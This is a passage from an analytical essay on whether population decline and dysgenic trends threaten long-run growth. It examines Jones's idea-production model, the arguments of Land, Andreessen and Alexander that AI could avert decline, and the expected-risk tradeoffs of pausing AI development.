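If *g* and η are both 1%, the ceiling is exp(1), or about 2.7 times the present level, because all future research by the shrinking population adds up to only a hundred years of work at the present scale. If the population instead declines by 0.7% a year, as a fertility rate of 1.66 implies, the ceiling is about 4.2 times the present level.

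This version is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each researcher can go on raising knowledge by the same percentage. In a second version, ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and researchers may duplicate one another's work:

growth rate of *A* = α*N*^λ*A*^(−β).

A larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster, and a λ below 1 means that doubling the researchers less than doubles the results. The ceiling becomes

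(1 + β*g*/λη)^(1/β)

times the present level. Economists have estimated β at about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is ¾. With *g* and η still at 1%, the first pair gives 4^(1/3), or 1.6, and the second gives 1.9. People would end up 60 to 90% richer than today instead of 170% richer. They would also slow down sooner, covering half the distance to the ceiling in about 50 to 75 years, compared with 97 in the simple version. (Jones prints longer times, which match a population decline of 0.5% a year.)

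In both versions, the last generations are richer than people are now, but the model assumes that knowledge is never lost. If it were lost at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall. The isolated inhabitants of Tasmania did lose technology over thousands of years, but Michael Kremer, the economist who drew attention to their case, thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

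The ceiling on knowledge exists only because the population never stops shrinking. If the population settled at two billion, or even two hundred million, knowledge would keep growing without limit in both versions, though more and more slowly in the second. A temporary decline would delay progress, perhaps by centuries, but would not cause the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

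In Jones's model, parents don't consider that their children's ideas will benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A society that corrects this early can return to lasting growth, but if it waits too long, its population becomes so small relative to existing knowledge that a few more people would add almost nothing to it, and even the best policy in the model lets the decline continue.

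### More research from fewer people

The model assumes that the share of people who do research stays constant, which is doubtful. In *Will Fewer Kids mean Fewer Scientists*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2025), points out that billions of young people, particularly girls, do not get the education they need to become researchers. He guesses from the number of Google Scholar profiles that the world has about three million active researchers. A population of one billion could supply as many if 0.3% of people did research, or perhaps 1% including assistants and technicians. He adds that if the finance industry were smaller, some of the world's cleverest people could go back to working on science.

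The estimate is rough, but the argument would hold even if it were well off. On Quiggin's figures, the share of people doing research would have to rise about eightfold from today's level. In Jones's simple version, that would offset some 300 years of population decline at 0.7% a year. The share can't keep rising forever, so Quiggin's argument addresses the fear of a small population but not of an endlessly shrinking one. Jones has made a point similar to Quiggin's. An overview of his work, quoted in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, lists the talent the world has missed in China, in India and among women as a force that could sustain growth.

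The demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz go further and argue that low fertility may be good for the economy. IIASA's *Is low fertility really economic threat* reports their view that better education, more people in work and higher productivity can outweigh the effects of fewer births. This is a reasonable reply to fears about pensions and labor shortages in the next few decades. It is less useful against Jones, because his model is about where higher productivity comes from.

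AI could sustain growth by doing research that would otherwise require more people. If the human population is *N* and AI systems contribute as much research as *M* people would, knowledge grows at the rate α(*N* + *M*). As *N* shrinks, this rate falls toward α*M* instead of zero, so knowledge keeps growing without limit even if *M* stays constant. If *M* grows, progress can speed up even as the population declines. Jones names AI among the developments that could make his model fail as a forecast, and Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick also acknowledge that it could change their outlook.

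By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs and software that would once have required trained researchers. But the formula assumes that machines can replace people at every stage. If some steps still need humans, such as running clinical trials or deciding which results to trust, a shortage of people could delay the rest. Even on the earliest of the main forecasts, though, the population will not begin to shrink for another thirty years, which gives AI decades to improve first. Without advanced AI, the world would have to rely on educating more of its people and employing more of them in research.

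## The argument that a future without AI would decline

Nick Land, Marc Andreessen and Scott Alexander have each argued that AI could rescue humanity, or at least intelligence, from decline. Land writes about genetic decline and Andreessen about a shrinking workforce. Alexander lists several dangers, with low fertility and dysgenic pressure last.

### Land's IQ shredders

Land is a British philosopher and a leading voice of neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy and egalitarian politics. His argument, which Isegoria's blog post *IQ Shredders* (2014) reproduces at length, starts with Singapore and Hong Kong. In his account, these cities attract talented people from abroad because they are safe and prosperous and have immigration rules that favor such people. The cities then draw as much paid work as they can from every adult, and birth rates collapse. Pollack's *The Problem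 With Singapore* (2015) credits the term "IQ shredder" to the blogger Spandrell and contrasts it with a brain drain, in which emigrants still pass their talents on to children in another country instead of remaining childless.

Land wrote that the "most hard-core capitalist response" would be to turn humanity into "auto-intelligenic robotized capital" before the supply of talent runs out, so that machines that raise their own intelligence would take over from people. He called this a suggestion and did not expect other reactionaries to like it. First Things' *A Primer on Neo-Reaction* gives a milder reading, in which machines that do mental work, or technologies that make people cleverer, remove the incentive that draws talent into such cities.

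Land called the rate of loss "obviously unsustainable" without estimating it, but it is probably tiny. Singapore and Hong Kong hold less than 0.2% of the world's people. If cities like them together held ten times that share, their residents' genetic values averaged 10 IQ points above the world mean, and city life halved their number of children, the world average would fall by about 0.1 points a generation, by the Robertson–Price identity. If every rich country counts as a shredder, Land's claim becomes the ordinary dysgenic claim, and the Icelandic and American estimates for that are 0.2 to 0.3 points a decade.

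His remedy also appeals only to someone who values intelligence regardless of who has it. Anyone who wants human beings to keep their abilities would lose far more by replacing humans than by letting those abilities decline.

### Andreessen's shrinking workforce

Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks AI is arriving "at the perfect moment to counter demographic collapse and declining productivity", according to the notes to *Marc Andreessen*, a January 2026 interview in Lenny's Newsletter. He argues, without making any claim about genes, that economies short of workers would shrink and that AI can do the missing work.

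Andreessen also calls the panic about AI and jobs "totally off base", so his position is consistent. In Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022), Alexander pointed out that it is odd to fear both a labor shortage and mass unemployment from automation. But Andreessen's argument only gives a benefit of having AI and doesn't give a reason to expect disaster without it. A labor shortage also raises wages, and high wages encourage people to invent labor-saving machines. Alexander noted that some historians explain the Industrial Revolution this way.

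### Alexander's warning

In an October 2023 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reviewed a debate about pausing AI among people who worry about existential risk. He wrote that if AI never came, he expected the future to be "short and grim". He thought humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology, such as engineered pathogens. If it didn't, he expected stagnation, authoritarian or mob rule, collapsing fertility and dysgenics to impoverish the world. Without AI, he saw a more than 50% chance that within 100 years "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%.

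Alexander did not divide the 50% among these causes, so it is not his estimate of the danger from dysgenics or depopulation alone. He wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer while adding little to the risk of social collapse, and he did not conclude that developers should hurry. He was willing to consider a pause that lasted until regulators were ready, or one that began just before AI became dangerous, but he worried about a ban lasting generations.

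Alexander has since defended a pause without repeating the worry. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), an imaginary supporter proposes a mutual pause by the United States and China to an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral one. In *Open Thread 427*, Alexander answered complaints about the post by agreeing that good objections to a pause exist. Neither post mentions the decline argument, but he may still believe it, since the first was a satire on one particular misunderstanding.

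The 2023 argument depends on four premises: that without advanced AI the world will probably decline or destroy itself, that only AI or genetic enhancement could prevent this, that a pause could last long enough for the decline to happen, and that the probability of such a future can be weighed against the probability that AI kills everyone.

### The evidence for decline

Alexander supported his list of social dangers with links, which David Mathers examined one by one in a comment on the Astral Codex Ten essay. The link on technology was about slower progress, not a collapse. The link on the economy was about cost disease, the tendency of some services to become ever more expensive. Mathers replied that cost disease had accompanied two centuries of growth, and another commenter added that growth causes it, because rising productivity in some industries raises wages everywhere, including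 in industries that have not improved. The links on politics were about definitions of democracy, intolerance among American liberals and competition between governments. Mathers observed that the Soviet Union and China after 1980 had grown while tolerating far less dissent.

The last link, on fertility and dysgenics, led to Alexander's own 2022 essay, which argued that neither is as threatening as some people believe. He called the claim that underpopulation could cause extinction "100% false". Under the heading "Dysgenics Is Real But Pretty Slow", he accepted the Icelandic figure of a decline of 0.3 IQ points a decade, which would bring the American average to about 97.5 by 2100. He did not expect this to be "directly" apocalyptic, though he suspected that societies are very sensitive to small changes in average IQ.

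On innovation, he guessed that discoveries get harder so quickly that research would slow to a tenth of its current pace in a century unless the number of researchers grew tenfold. A 30% fall in population would then reduce the pace in 2100 from 10% of today's to 7%. On these numbers, a future without AI could well stagnate, mostly because ideas are harder to find, with lower birth rates adding only slightly to the slowdown. Stagnation would also leave people about as rich as they had become, so their situation would be very different from Venezuela's.

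Alexander could answer that the 2022 essay took AI for granted. Its final argument was that some technology would transform the world before 2100, so nobody needed to worry about population trends after that. This reassurance doesn't apply to a world without AI. The other one still does, because a decline of 2.5 IQ points by 2100 is small with or without AI. Mathers called the case for collapse "an incredibly slender basis" for worry, and he was right about the social half of the prediction.

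Engineered pathogens are a more serious threat, because one release could kill a great many people at once. But this threat only partly supports the case for building AI. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a well-designed superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, but that specialized systems short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make them. Humanity would have to get through the dangerous period with those specialized systems before it had a superintelligence to protect it.

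### Other ways out

Alexander knew of only one other technology that could "flip the gameboard", genetic enhancement, and he thought governments were even more likely to ban it. Many countries do already forbid editing the DNA of embryos. His prediction is less convincing for choosing among embryos during IVF, because the laboratory methods that clinics already use to screen for disease can also supply a polygenic score for education. In a comment on the Isegoria post, the blogger Gwern agreed with Land that low fertility among talented people creates selection pressure, but expected embryo selection to arrive within a generation or two, before IQ shredders could do much damage.

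Choosing the embryo with the highest education score out of five would raise a child's IQ by about two points on average, if family background accounts for a third of the 3.8 IQ points associated with each standard deviation of the Icelandic score. That assumption leaves 2.5 points per standard deviation. Scores vary about 0.7 times as much among siblings as in the population, and the best of five embryos averages 1.16 sibling standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is 2.5 × 0.7 × 1.16, or about two points. The Icelandic decline, extrapolated to all genetic variants, is 0.9 points over a thirty-year generation, so parents would have to select about 45% of all children this way to cancel it.

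That is far beyond what IVF clinics could manage now. With a complete score of the kind Kong and colleagues assumed, the gain would be nearly six points and the required share about 15%. The method therefore could not solve the problem quickly, but a decline of three IQ points per century leaves time to improve it. The method would not raise birth rates, and Gebru and Torres would object to it as eugenics.

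Some of the firmest opponents of AI are counting on human enhancement. Bostrom recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI, have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity build superintelligence safely later.

A pause today would also leave existing AI in use. The supporter in Alexander's 2026 dialogue explains that both countries would slow only the training of new systems. A pause in 2023 would have preserved chatbots, but by late 2026 existing systems already contribute to research, and in Jones's model even a constant contribution could keep knowledge growing. A pause on training could therefore no longer bring about the future in Alexander's warning, where AI never comes.

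### How long a pause could last

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Temporary bans can become permanent, as when Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of the country's exit from nuclear energy. But scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

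Barnett nevertheless thought that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because AI keeps getting cheaper to train. The price of computation has halved every two or three years. If an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, that trend alone would cancel the increase within about a decade. In computer vision, better algorithms have also halved the computing power needed for a given result about every nine months. Together, the two trends would cancel the increase in roughly two years. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that a pause would more likely collapse, because governments would rather give it up than accept totalitarianism.

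Alexander mostly agreed that a pause would be temporary. A forecasting tool gave 2040 as the date for transformative AI, and the strictest limits on computing power he could enter delayed it only to 2070. But he was not fully reassured, because Californians a century ago would have been astonished by how effectively their state would come to block new housing. Barnett replied by email that a ban on housing can tolerate exceptions, but a US ban on AI fails if someone trains it in Switzerland. He added that Alexander's forecast of totalitarianism, fertility collapse and dysgenics was nearly as extreme as a forecast that governments would ban AI worldwide, and that it made little sense to take one seriously and dismiss the other.

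In reply, Alexander imagined regulation slowing hardware and algorithms so much that AI never becomes cheap "before civilization loses its ability to do technological advance entirely". He considered this more likely than a global police state. But in this scenario the pause becomes permanent only because civilization is already failing, which is what the argument was meant to show. His dates are also hard to reconcile with the argument. If a pause can last until 2070 at most, and the social trends take "a few generations" to reach a crisis, AI would arrive before the crisis does.

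### Comparing 50% with 20%

Alexander's two percentages measure different outcomes. A world that resembled Venezuela would be poor and badly governed, but its people could still rebuild, whereas nobody would recover if AI destroyed the world. If, for example, 20 of Alexander's 50 percentage points stood for extinction and the other 30 for a reversible decline, someone concerned only with permanent losses would compare a 20% risk without AI to a 20% risk from AI.

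The two figures also cover different periods, since the 50% builds up over a century. For the sake of argument, treat every outcome in it as equal to extinction, and assume that AI, if it goes well, ends all the other dangers. Let *p* be the risk from AI without a pause, *p*′ the risk after one, and *d* the risk of some other disaster during the pause. A pause breaks even when

(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*′) = 1 − *p*.

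At a constant rate, a 50% risk per century is about 6.7% per decade. With *p* at 20%, a ten-year pause therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk from AI to about 14%.

A constant rate of risk is a better assumption for pathogens than for slow trends such as dysgenic selection and fertility decline. In ten years, selection at the Icelandic rate would lower average IQ by 0.3 points, and world population would still be rising. If the risk starts at zero and grows steadily, and still totals 50% over the century, the risk in the first decade is 0.7%. The pause then breaks even if it lowers the risk from AI to 19.4%, so almost any improvement in safety would justify it.

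| Length of pause | Other risk, constant rate | Break-even AI risk | Other risk, steadily growing rate | Break-even AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7% | 14.3% | 0.7% | 19.4% |
| 30 years | 18.8% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 14.9% |
| 50 years | 29.3% | none | 15.9% | 4.9% |

By Alexander's own numbers, a fifty-year pause is very hard to justify, but a ten-year pause may well be worth it, which is close to what he concluded. A short pause does less harm if the decline is slow, so the claim that dysgenic pressure or depopulation takes generations is a reason to be patient about AI.

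A pause might not make AI safer. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that it would drive research to less careful countries, and that computing power would accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. If she was right, a pause could leave *p*′ higher than *p*, and one could reject it without any calculation about decline.

### Risking extinction to avoid decline

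Even if a comparison of expected benefits and harms favored developing AI, it would not establish who has the right to take the risk. An AI catastrophe would kill billions of people, including children, who never agreed to that risk, and it would have been taken to spare their descendants a gradual decline. Bostrom puts the objection as a question: would it not be "wildly irresponsible" to expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation?

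He answers that waiting is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 620 million over a ten-year pause, and they would not have chosen the pause either. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so building it raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if successful AI added only 20 years. In his more elaborate models, where safety research reduces the danger over time, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years once the most capable systems exist.

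A heart patient, however, consents only for himself, while the timing of superintelligence affects everyone. Bostrom grants that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want it sooner than people who are young and comfortable, so any date favors some people and disadvantages others. Age does not decide everyone's view. In *full speed ahead* (2026), Häggström says he is 58, wonders whether AI will kill him before he is 65, and finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

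Bostrom is right that a pause would impose risks on people who did not choose them, so lack of consent counts against pausing as well as against continuing AI development. It counts more heavily against continuing, which could end in extinction, because people who regret a pause can lift it.

His reply also gives little support to an argument from slow decline. His models count only the interests of people alive now, and most of the victims of dysgenic pressure or depopulation are not yet born. Counting future generations would include these victims, but it would also make extinction vastly worse, since none of those generations would exist. Bostrom reasoned this way two decades ago and, as Barnett recalls, concluded that a delay of over ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. By that reasoning, only an irreversible decline would justify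 taking the risk.
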